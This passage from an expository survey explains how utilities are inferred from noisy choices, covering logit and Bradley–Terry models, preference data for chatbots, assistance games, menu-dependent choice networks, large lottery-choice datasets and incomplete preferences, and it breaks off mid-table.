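The log odds are (u(40) − 0.5)/s in the first row and (u(40) − 0.7)/s in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2/s = 2, so s = 0.1 and u(40) = 0.6. The model predicts she will take the $40 only 12% of the time when the chance of $100 is 0.8, which a third question can test. She would split her choices evenly when the chance of $100 is 0.6, and the learner could have found u(40) from that point alone under any symmetric noise.

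Chen and Liu require only that u rises with the payment, is concave, and is never steeper than a set limit; they don't assume a formula for it. Any local optimum of the fitting problem is then also a global one. In simulations with an artificial investor, adding these requirements gave better estimates than using the choices alone.

The model assumes that a person's choices between lotteries and the noise in her choices both measure the same gap in utility between two acts. Her choices between lotteries show how much risk she will take to get the better act, and the noise shows how reliably she can tell the two apart. Someone might always tell $40 from $50 and still care little about the difference. If the two scales differ, the model's predictions for some lotteries will be wrong, and an observer who fits only one kind of data won't notice.

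### When some differences are hard to see

Companies that build chatbots show people pairs of answers, fit a Bradley–Terry utility to their choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high utility. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that the fit can fail because people notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log odds of picking x over y are

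η + β(v(x) − v(y)),

where v is the utility the person would assign after careful thought, β is the attention she gives to the difference, and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick the first answer. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few people notice.

Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose utilities are 2, 1 and 0. At one of the noise levels Xing considers, the figures are:

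| Pair | Utility gap | Attention β | Log odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The better answer wins a majority in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. If people judge each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. When every pair appears equally often, the fit ranks answers by total wins. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, about 1.11 for B and 0 for C. More data of the same kind would leave these scores about the same.

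A learner can detect this case because Bradley–Terry utilities fit exactly only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero. Here, the log odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing finds cycles larger than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

Passing the test doesn't show that the utilities are right. If people habitually favour shorter answers, and this adds a fixed amount to each short answer's appeal, all the cycles still add up to zero and the habit becomes part of the fitted utility. If η can take any value for each pair, every possible v fits the data, because η can make up the difference. Even without defaults, a learner that lets β vary freely can fit any v that puts the more popular answer higher in each pair, so the frequencies determine only an order and not a cardinal scale.

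In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, fitting it gives the utilities whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often, so the result depends on which questions the observer asks. In Xing's example, if people compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C, the fit puts A above B by about 0.33, even though nothing about the people has changed.

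Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model holds if and only if the choice probabilities could have come from drawing winners from one pool and losers independently from another. An act's utility is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners' pool to its share of the losers' pool. An act that is three times as common among winners as among losers has a utility of ln 3, or about 1.1. A company can make this condition hold by taking its good answers from one source and its bad answers from another. The model will then fit perfectly because of how the company built the data, so the fit is not evidence that people have such utilities.

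### What pairs hide

The logit model also assumes that the noise on one act is unrelated to the noise on another, which is often false. Suppose the lunch counter sells salad, tomato soup and lentil soup, and a customer likes them equally on average. On a cold day she likes both soups more, so the noise on one soup is correlated with the noise on the other.

Only choices from all three options can reveal this, because she splits evenly between any two of them whatever the correlation. With Gaussian noise, she takes salad a third of the time if the noise is independent, and 43% if the correlation between the soups is 0.8. As the correlation approaches 1, salad's share approaches a half, because the two soups act almost as a single option. The logit model predicts a third in every case. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a bus company divides its red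 buses between two makers and the logit model wrongly predicts that more people will prefer a red bus to a blue one.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that in every Gaussian model with three or more acts, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give the same choices from pairs. They also prove that choices from menus of three determine the average utilities and correlations, apart from a zero and a unit. They fix the unit by setting the total amount of noise, so here too the scale comes from the noise.

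Cherapanamjeri and colleagues are mainly interested in the case where the noise represents differences between people. If people who like tomato soup usually like lentil soup, a learner that knows the correlation can use one customer's choice of tomato soup to predict what else she will like. They report that adding larger menus improved such personal predictions on several real datasets.

### Mistakes that repeat

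So far the errors have been random, and a long enough record averages them out, but many real mistakes are systematic. A man who sincerely wants to stop smoking may still light a cigarette on 95% of the occasions when he could. Under the logit model with s = 1, smoking is then better for him by 2.9, the log odds of his choosing it. The model cannot represent a mistake that he makes most of the time.

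Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for methods that infer goals from a series of actions, using a model of how goals produce behaviour. Different goals may produce the same behaviour even when the model is correct, and the model may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so they ask how inaccurate it can be before the inferred goals are wrong. They derive exact conditions for three common models, in which people act optimally, follow a version of the logit rule, or trade off reward against randomness in their actions.

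Even consistent choices can mislead a learner with the wrong model. Suppose someone always takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but always takes $11 in 31 days over $10 in 30 days. Most methods assume that people discount each day's delay by the same percentage, which implies the same preference in both cases. If the discount over a month is small, a learner that assumes this and models choices as randomly noisy treats the two choices as conflicting evidence and infers that the person is nearly indifferent, when she has a firm preference each time. Psychologists find that people often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and a model that includes this explains both choices.

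Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which false models led to large errors in the inferred goals and more accurate models led to smaller ones, which supports using better psychology. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference. An observer with an excellent model of a person's biases could therefore still draw the wrong conclusions by misdescribing the options she had.

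### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

Instead of assuming a model of error, a learner might try to infer the person's errors and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't do this. They describe a person by her goals and a planner, meaning whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. Their argument runs as follows:

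1. Someone who knew everything a person would ever do would still see only the combined effect of her goals and her planner.
2. For any goals whatever, some planner turns them into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the goals and produces the behaviour anyway.
3. So behaviour alone rules out no goals.
4. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd.
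5. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the goals or the planner that doesn't come from the behaviour.

The shop clerk follows a rule: she refuses, inspects or refunds depending on how probable she thinks a defect is. At least four explanations fit:

- She has the utilities in her table and picks the act with the highest expected utility.
- She has no goals and just follows this rule.
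- Her only goal is to follow this rule.
- Her utilities are the reverse of those in the table, and she always picks the act with the lowest expected utility.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any such program has to generate the clerk's behaviour, and the programs for the second and third explanations need to do little else. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since they differ by two minus signs. But a machine that used the fourth to infer what the clerk wanted, and acted on the result, would turn away customers with defective items.

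Step 4 is the most open to dispute. Simplicity misleads the observer only if the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and point out that real biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it.

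This shows that the true explanation is long, but the behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might contain the person's real goals and biases. If so, the "no goals" explanation would have to include that program. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, since a "law" that lists everything that happens also fits.

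That objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because picking the lowest value is no more complicated than picking the highest. A weak assumption does rule it out: people choose better acts more often than worse ones. The probit and logit models include this assumption, as does the theorem of Chambers and colleagues on recovering preferences from people who make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. The argument from steps 1 to 3 is sound even if we reject step 4, and it implies that every utility in this literature depends on some assumption of this kind.

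An observer can sometimes identify a specific mistake by making a modest assumption. If he assumes that the person who paid to bet on a coin's "due" side cares only about money, he can infer from her choices that she has a false belief about coins.

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says that the result is not a radical scepticism about knowing what people want. He considers two possibilities. In the optimistic one, a learner needs only a few labelled examples of preferences and biases to make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want, and can learn the rest from those. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. A learner without a basic grasp of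 the distinction couldn't use the psychology papers, because it would treat them as more behaviour to predict.

In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone's preferences and beliefs are the same in both cases, any difference between their actions and their approval must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in what they say they want. This adds a second source of evidence, but the observer still has to assume that approval is less biased than action.

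Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, collected evidence of this kind in a laboratory. They gave people an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices conflicted with an axiom she had endorsed, they let her reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them. Savage had done the same with Allais's problem. He first chose against his own sure-thing principle, then reversed one of the choices and said he had "corrected an error".

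This seems to mean that some violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, which are better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion. But this doesn't cover every inconsistency. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that choices that vary with context should not be treated as errors of reasoning. A person may be more drawn to a cake at the front of a display than to one at the back. Her choices are inconsistent, but she has not reasoned badly, and there may be no true preference underneath for an observer to find.

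In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even if people are fully rational and the data are unlimited. In the logit formula, for example, adding 10 to the utility of every option on a menu doesn't change the gaps between them, so the choices from that menu stay the same. The lunch customer's choices between soup and salad therefore can't show whether she is happier on cold days or warm ones.

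### Acting for someone who makes mistakes

Assumptions about error matter most when someone else acts on the inferred utility. Benavoli and colleagues study this in the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. A machine has found a new act that might be better than what the person would otherwise do. It can carry out the act, do nothing, or ask her to allow or block it. Its goal is to maximize her utility.

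Suppose the machine has learned from a person's past choices that her gain in utility from the new act follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. There is then a 31% chance that the new act is worse. If the machine asks her and she never makes mistakes, she blocks the act in exactly those cases. If her comparison is noisy, she sometimes blocks a good act or allows a bad one. The table assumes this noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the utility difference between the two acts.

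| What the machine knows about the gain | It acts | It asks a flawless person | It asks a noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| exactly 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

Doing nothing is worth 0. The general formula for asking is

mΦ(m/r) + (w²/r)φ(m/r), with r = √(w² + t²),

where m is the average gain, w is the machine's uncertainty about it, t is the noise in her comparison, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For the noisy person in the first row, m = 1, w = 2 and t = 1, so r = 2.24 and the two terms are 0.67 and 0.65.

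Asking is valuable because the person knows something that the machine doesn't. If the machine already knows that the gain is exactly 1, asking can only reduce the expected gain, because she allows the act 84% of the time and the gain is lost otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an uncertain machine should always ask a person who makes no mistakes, and that a machine with no uncertainty should never ask a person who does make them. When the machine is uncertain and the person makes mistakes, it has to compare the average gain with and without asking. If its belief about the gain has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, asking gives the higher average until the noise reaches about 3.3.

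In the first row, the machine should still ask the noisy person as long as the interruption lowers her utility by less than 0.32. If the machine has no uncertainty, it will act without asking whenever the interruption lowers her utility at all, even if she never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values her supervisory role shouldn't penalise the machine for asking.

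Her mistakes can also affect which act the machine suggests. Suppose a second new act has the same average gain of 1 but a standard deviation of 0.3. She would allow it 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the first. But suggesting the first and letting her decide is worth 1.32 on average, compared with 0.85 for the second. Benavoli and colleagues use the term "corporate" for the strategy of suggesting whatever the person is most likely to accept. They note that companies often charge by use, and so earn more when people interact with their systems frequently.

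All these averages require a cardinal scale. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The average is 1, so acting is better than doing nothing. Another utility that ranks the acts in the same order could turn these gains into 1 and −3, making the average −1. Asking a person who makes no mistakes is best on either scale, because she allows the act only when it is an improvement. If she does make mistakes, whether it is better to act without asking her depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which we can infer from choices only with an assumption such as a noise model.

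When noise is the machine's only source of scale, getting the overall size of the noise wrong doesn't affect whether it acts or asks, because doubling the assumed noise also doubles every estimated gap. But the machine can decide wrongly if the noise varies. Suppose it learned from hurried clicks and assumes a noise of 4 for a question about the new act. It calculates that asking is worth only 0.94, so it acts without asking her. If she would have thought about this question carefully, with a noise of 1, asking would have been worth 1.32.

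## When the value of an act depends on the other options

Noise models allow a person to choose differently from the same menu on different days, but they still give each act one utility, whatever the other options are. Researchers in psychology and marketing have found systematic exceptions to this assumption. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them and proposes two ways for a machine to learn choices that depend on the whole menu.

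### Three effects of adding an option

Suppose a traveller is choosing between hotel A, rated 6 out of 10 by guests, at €60 a night, and hotel B, rated 8, at €100. The booking site then adds hotel C. The table gives an invented example of each effect.

| Effect | Hotel C | Choice from A and B | Choice from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | rated 7, €110 | she books A | she books B |
| Compromise | rated 10, €170 | she books A | she books B |
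| Similarity | rated 8, €101 | of 100 travellers, 40 book A and 60 book B | 40 book A, 30 book B and 30 book C |

In the attraction effect, C is worse than B on both price and rating, which makes B look good. In the compromise effect, C is an extreme option that makes B the middle one. Both effects violate the Chernoff condition, because the traveller accepts B from the full menu but rejects it from the menu without C. They also violate the Aizerman condition, because removing C, which she rejected, makes A acceptable. No single utility fits her choices, nor does any set of utilities under the undominated rule or the best-on-one rule.

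Suppose a random utility model adds noise to each hotel's utility, and the noise is the same on every menu. Adding hotel C to a menu of A and B can then never make B more popular, because whenever B has the highest total of utility and noise among the three, it also has a higher total than A. If C raises B's share of bookings from 40% to 55%, no such model fits.

The similarity effect, by contrast, can occur even if every traveller has an ordinary utility. Adding C changes the most popular hotel from B to A, so the group's choice violates Chernoff. This happens if forty travellers like A best, thirty rank B just above C, and thirty rank C just above B. An observer who sees only the totals therefore can't conclude that any individual lacks a utility. As with the two soups, the logit model fails because it requires the ratio of A's bookings to B's to stay at 2 to 3.

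### Two ways to let the menu in

An observer could make any of these choices consistent by including the whole menu in each act's description, but could not then predict choices from new menus. Pfannschmidt and colleagues instead use a utility U(x, M) that depends on both the act x and the menu M, and restrict how the menu can affect it.

Their first design, called FETA (First Evaluate Then Aggregate), scores an act against each rival and averages the scores:

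U(x, M) = U₀(x) + the average of U₁(x, y) over the other acts y in M.

U₀ is the act's own utility, and U₁ is a correction for the presence of each other option. The model reproduces the attraction effect if, for example, U₀ is 1 for hotel A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, and U₁ is 1 for B in the presence of C and 0 for every other pair. When only A and B are available, A has the higher utility, 1 to 0.8. When C is also available, B's utility rises to 0.8 + (0 + 1)/2 = 1.3, which is higher than A's utility of 1.

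FETA can't represent every choice function. On a menu of four acts, the utility of a exceeds that of b by D + s(x) + s(y), where x and y are the other two acts, D depends only on a and b, and s(x) and s(y) are the amounts by which x and y shift the gap. Suppose a person takes a from {a, b, c, x} and from {a, b, c, y}, but b from {a, b, x, y}. Adding the first two gaps and subtracting the third gives D + 2s(c), which must be positive. Now suppose she makes the opposite choice from each menu when two different acts, x′ and y′, replace x and y. By the same calculation, D + 2s(c) must be negative. So FETA can't fit all six choices, because the effect of c on this person's choices depends on which other acts are present.

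FATE (First Aggregate Then Evaluate) summarises the menu before it scores anything:

U(x, M) = U′(x, the average of φ(y) over all acts y in M),

where φ turns each act into one or more numbers. In an example from Pfannschmidt and colleagues, φ is 1, 2, 3 and 6 for acts a, b, c and d. The average is 2 for the menu {a, b, c} and 3 for {a, b, d}, so U′ can rank a above b when the average is 2 and below b when it is 3.

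If the acts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, FATE can represent any choice function on finite menus. The proof assigns each act a different prime number and sets φ of the act to the logarithm of that prime. Because each whole number factors into primes in only one way, no two menus have the same average φ. The average therefore identifies the menu, so U′ can give 1 to the acts the person accepted from it and 0 to the rest. This is the same empty redescription as before, written as a network. FATE's predictions about new menus therefore depend on how the network generalises, not on any restriction in the formula.

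### What the networks learned

Pfannschmidt and colleagues built a neural network for each design and compared them with RankNet, a network that gives each option a single utility. The table shows the percentage of menus for which each network picked the right option.

| Task | RankNet | FETA | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of ten points, the one closest to the others overall | 53.1 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Of ten handwritten digits, the one that appears only once | 13.4 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
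| Of ten handwritten digits, one of the most frequent | 28.4 | 90.8 | 66.9 |
| The most relevant web page for a search | 28.7 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
| The hotel a user booked from a list | 21.0 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| A person's favourite of ten kinds of sushi | 27.2 | 29.5 | 32.2 |

The first three tasks are artificial, designed so that the right answer depends on the menu. A single utility is almost useless for finding the digit that appears only once, because no digit is more likely than another to be the odd one out. The advantage of the menu-dependent networks is much smaller on data from real users, and it nearly disappears on hotel bookings. Pfannschmidt and colleagues suggest that context effects may be weaker in those data, or that their networks can't yet capture them fully.

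Even the sushi result isn't clear evidence of context effects within a person. Each person ranked one set of ten items, and the item they ranked first is treated as their choice. Nobody ranked a second set, so the data can't show anyone reversing a preference when the menu changes. The gain could therefore come from differences between people, as in the similarity effect.

The networks can also accept several acts from a menu. In one task, each menu had 30 points, and the networks had to pick every point that no other point beat in both coordinates. This is the undominated rule with two utilities. FETA can represent this rule exactly by lowering an act's score for each rival that dominates it. It found exactly the right set on 68% of menus, compared with 51% for FATE and 6% for RankNet.

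A model that can represent a choice function doesn't necessarily learn it easily. In a simplified version of the task with unique digits, FETA reached 100% accuracy with 2,849 adjustable parameters. FATE reached slightly over 60% with about as many, and needed 5,985 parameters and more training to reach 100%.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

The largest test of menu dependence in people uses gambles with stated probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to infer beliefs. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that simulate people, the full dataset has 14,568 questions and 14,711 participants, all American workers on Amazon Mechanical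 Turk. In one question, the first gamble pays $26 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses $1, while the second pays $21 with probability 0.95 and otherwise $23. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that about 16 people answered each problem, and each person answered 20 problems and received a tenth of their winnings from one of them as a bonus.

Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks under progressively weaker assumptions:

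- **Expected utility:** the network learns a utility for each payoff and weights it by the stated probability.
- **Prospect theory:** it also learns how people distort the probabilities.
- **Value-based:** it can give each gamble any value, as long as that value doesn't depend on the other gamble.
- **Menu-dependent:** it sees both gambles at once and can predict any probability of choosing the first.

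The value-based class contains every utility over gambles, combined with logit noise, so comparing it with the menu-dependent class tests whether one number per act is enough.

The networks trained on about 9,000 problems and predicted choices on about 1,000 new ones. The expected-utility network predicted the majority's choice on 81.4% of problems, the prospect-theory network on 82.3%, and the menu-dependent network on 84.8%. Moving from prospect theory to the value-based class reduced the squared error in predicted choice frequencies more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other reduced it the most.

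These gains depended on the amount of data. With at most a few hundred problems, as in earlier experiments, theories designed by people generally predicted better than the networks. The expected-utility network needed a quarter of the data to beat every utility formula proposed by researchers, and the prospect-theory network needed a fifth to beat its rivals. A popular version of prospect theory that never favours a dominated gamble did better than the simpler version on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. The menu-dependent network needed more data than the simpler networks, but eventually had the lowest error of the four.

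To find out which information about the options mattered, Peterson and colleagues kept the form of prospect theory but let the utility of each payoff depend on other information. Adding the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but adding the payoffs in the other gamble improved them a lot. They then built a simpler model, the mixture of theories, which blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. One of the utility functions gives extra weight to losses, and the blend depends on both gambles. When one gamble dominates the other, the model predicts a fixed probability of error without this calculation. It predicted 84.2% of majority choices and needed less data than the unrestricted network.

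### What else could explain the gain

The value-based class assumes that the noise is the same for every pair. Suppose gamble A pays $50 on heads and nothing on tails, B pays $51 on heads and $1 on tails, and C pays $25 for certain. People might choose B over A 95% of the time because B is obviously better, but split evenly between A and C. Logit noise of a fixed size would then imply that they choose B over C 95% of the time, but 52% is more plausible. A menu-dependent network can fit all three frequencies. A utility that puts B slightly above A and C can also fit them if the noise is lower for pairs that are easy to compare. Peterson and colleagues found the largest differences between the simpler theories and the menu-dependent network in problems where one gamble dominates the other, as B dominates A, and in problems that set a likely loss against high uncertainty.

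Combining data from different people can also create apparent menu effects. If three workers rank three gambles abc, bca and cab, two prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. No utility fits the majority's choices, although one fits each worker's own choices. Peterson and colleagues partly address this with a second dataset of 1,000 problems, in which they found similar results for individual participants. They also adjusted the mixture of theories to each person, which gave an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula for prospect theory. But that comparison doesn't include an unrestricted utility over gambles.

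Careless answers are a third possibility. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with earlier laboratory experiments. Networks trained on either source predicted the other badly. When one gamble dominated the other, the proportion of participants who chose the better one was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

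Thomas and colleagues adjusted the predictions of a network trained on laboratory choices to allow for noisier choices online. They assumed that 27.6% of online workers guessed at random and that the log odds of everyone else's choices were 0.62 times as large as in the laboratory. Under these assumptions, a gamble that 95% of laboratory participants would choose is chosen by only 76% of online workers. The adjustment has only two parameters, but it reduced the network's squared error on the online data from 0.027 to 0.015, more than half way to the error of a network trained on those data. Some of what a network learns from choices13k is therefore inattention. However, the laboratory network also saw both gambles at once, so its success doesn't show that the laboratory participants had a menu-independent utility. Such noise also pulls every choice frequency towards 50% without changing which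 gamble the majority prefers, so it can't explain an improvement in predicting majorities.

### Newer models

Later work has improved the predictions, often by combining theory with machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reported on a competition to predict choices between lotteries. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST, a psychological model in which people consider expected payoffs and the chance of regretting their choice. Regret depends on what the other lottery would have paid, so BEAST is menu-dependent. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th. In the published version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that the combined model, now called BEAST-GB, predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained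 on extensive data. It also predicted well in new experimental settings.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched by computer for short formulas that fit the choices13k dataset. The search rediscovered expected utility and a version of prospect theory that predicted 82.4% of majority choices. The best-fitting formula values each gamble much as prospect theory does, then compares the two asymmetrically, concentrating on each gamble's advantage over the other. The menu affects this comparison but not the value of each gamble.

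Language models can also predict choices without an explicit utility. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts behaviour in many kinds of task. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) extended the large-scale approach to games, using over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network again predicted choices better than the leading theories.

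Such models don't necessarily explain the choices they predict. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a language model learned to reason about problems from choices13k before predicting people's choices. Its reasoning included psychological mechanisms such as "delay discounting" and "choice overload", although the example problems mention no delay and offer only two gambles.

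### How much a flexible theory would fit anyway

The Gaussian process's fit to people's valuations of lotteries was weak evidence for it, because it could also fit almost any invented valuations. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this kind of flexibility. For each invented dataset, they divide the theory's smallest possible error by the error of a naive rule. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 for a theory that fits every invented dataset exactly and 1 for one that never improves on the naive rule.

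They applied the measure to prospect theory, using 25 lotteries with two prizes each. They used the average payout as the naive rule and put the same limits on the invented valuations as in the Gaussian process comparison. In the theory, α sets the curvature of the utility of money, while γ and η set how people distort probabilities. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over the naive rule each version achieved.

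| Free parameters | Real valuations | Invented valuations | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 95% | 71% | 0.29 |
| γ and η | 91% | 51% | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 84% | 57% | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 18% | 19% | 0.81 |

Prospect theory with all three parameters fits people's valuations very well, but it also fits random valuations fairly well. The version with only γ and η fits people's valuations nearly as well and is much more restrictive, so its fit is better evidence that people distort probabilities. Expected utility with this simple curve fits people's valuations no better than random ones. For lotteries with three prizes, the restrictiveness of the three-parameter version rises to 0.50.

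By the same standard, a design that can represent any choice function has a restrictiveness of 0, so a good fit to recorded choices is not evidence for it. Peterson and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on new gambles, but Fudenberg and colleagues point out that such tests tend to favour more flexible models as the data grow. The menu-dependent network's success with 9,000 problems is good evidence that the simpler models are not exactly right, but weaker evidence about why they fail.

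### No utility, or a distorted one?

These results could mean that people have no utility over acts and work out what they want from whatever menu they face. They could also mean that people do have a utility over acts, but something distorts it when they choose. Attraction effects are the hardest evidence to reconcile with a stable utility, because neither the usual kinds of random noise nor differences between people can raise B's share when C appears. A systematic distortion could raise it if seeing C, a hotel clearly worse than B, made the traveller overrate B.

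Choices alone can't show which of these interpretations is right. Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that FETA's U₀ isn't identified, because the observer can subtract any amount from an act's own utility and add it to the act's score against every rival. For example, lowering hotel A's own utility from 1 to 0.3 and adding 0.7 to its score against B and against C leaves every predicted choice the same, but U₀ now ranks B above A. The choice between A and B alone isn't necessarily undistorted, because that pair is also a menu, and A may look better there than it would beside other hotels.

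For gambles, the evidence for a distorted utility seems somewhat stronger to the extent that the errors come from inattention or difficult comparisons. The effect of the rival gamble's payoffs is harder to classify, since it could be a bias or part of what people care about, such as regret. Either way, a single utility remains a useful approximation, because prospect theory, which gives each gamble one value, predicts the majority's choice on only 2.5 percentage points fewer problems than the unrestricted network.

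The distinction matters more to someone who wants to help the traveller than to someone who wants to predict her booking. Suppose the site lists C only to sell more rooms at B. If she has a stable utility that favours A, the site has led her to book the worse hotel, and an assistant should book A for her. If her preference depends on the menu, the assistant needs some other reason to favour one hotel. It could explain why the site lists C and let her choose again.

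## Choosers who find some acts incomparable

A traveller may also be unable to rank two hotels, whatever else the site lists. If she can save several hotels to a shortlist, she saves both. An observer who sees two acts in C(A) doesn't know whether she considers them equally good, can't tell them apart, or finds them incomparable. Someone booking for her can choose either hotel if they are equally good or nearly so, but if they are incomparable, each may be much better than the other in a respect she cares about.

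### Telling the kinds of hesitation apart

Savage's small bonus separates a clerk who is indifferent between refunding and inspecting from a clerk who is torn between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. It doesn't separate the torn clerk from one who can't discern small differences in utility, because both clerks still accept either act after the bonus. To tell these two apart, the observer can also offer the improved act alongside the original. The table lists what each clerk accepts when the bonus is 0.1.

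| Clerk | Inspect or refund | Inspect or refund with bonus | Refund or refund with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, at a probability of 3/4 | both | refund with bonus | refund with bonus |
| Threshold of 0.5, at a probability of 3/4 | both | both | both |
| Torn between 0.7 and 0.9 | both | both | refund with bonus |

The torn clerk notices the bonus, since it makes refunding better at either probability, but the bonus is too small to settle her choice between refunding and inspecting. The observer can also vary the bonus to find the range over which a clerk accepts both acts. For a clerk with a threshold of 0.5, this range is 1 unit wide for every pair. For the torn clerk, it is 1.6 units wide for refunding and inspecting and 4.8 for refunding and refusing, because the difference in expected utility between refunding and refusing changes more from one of her probabilities to the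 other.

The test isn't conclusive. A clerk with a single utility might find it easy to compare an act with an improved copy of itself and hard to compare it with anything else. She would then give the same answers as the torn clerk.

Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by a person's choices. Suppose she accepts both x and y when they are the only options. On their criterion, she is indifferent if she treats x and y as interchangeable on every other menu. She is indecisive if adding some third act z leads her to treat them differently, for instance by rejecting y but still accepting x. For the torn clerk, refunding with a bonus is such an act. The observer doesn't have to know what counts as a small bonus, because z can be any act that has this effect. Someone with a threshold also counts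 as indecisive, so the observer still needs the last column of the table.

Eliaz and Ok base their theory on a weaker version of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose y is on menu A. The usual axiom requires the person to accept y from A if she accepts some x from A and has accepted y from another menu containing x. The weaker axiom requires this only if, for every act she accepts from A, she has accepted y from some menu containing that act. The torn clerk's choices violate condition β and the usual axiom, but they satisfy the weaker axiom because she never accepts the plain refund when the bonus is available. With finitely many acts and a complete record, the weaker axiom is equivalent to Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman together, so it allows exactly the choices that Moulin's undominated rule can produce.

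### Choosing with a set of probabilities

The torn clerk has one taste and two probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, describe the general theory, which Truman Bewley developed. A person has a utility u over outcomes and a set Π of probabilities, and she ranks x at least as high as y only when

Σ p(s) u(x(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(y(s)) for every p in Π.

If some probabilities in the set favour x and others favour y, the two acts are incomparable. Robert Aumann proposed a counterpart in 1962, with one known probability and a set of tastes. Later theories allow sets of both. Someone who can't choose between two insurance policies may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to bear.

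A set of probabilities doesn't determine which acts she accepts from a larger menu. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her.

| Act | Value if the chance of rain is 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if it rains | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $10 if it stays dry | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| $4.50 for certain | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

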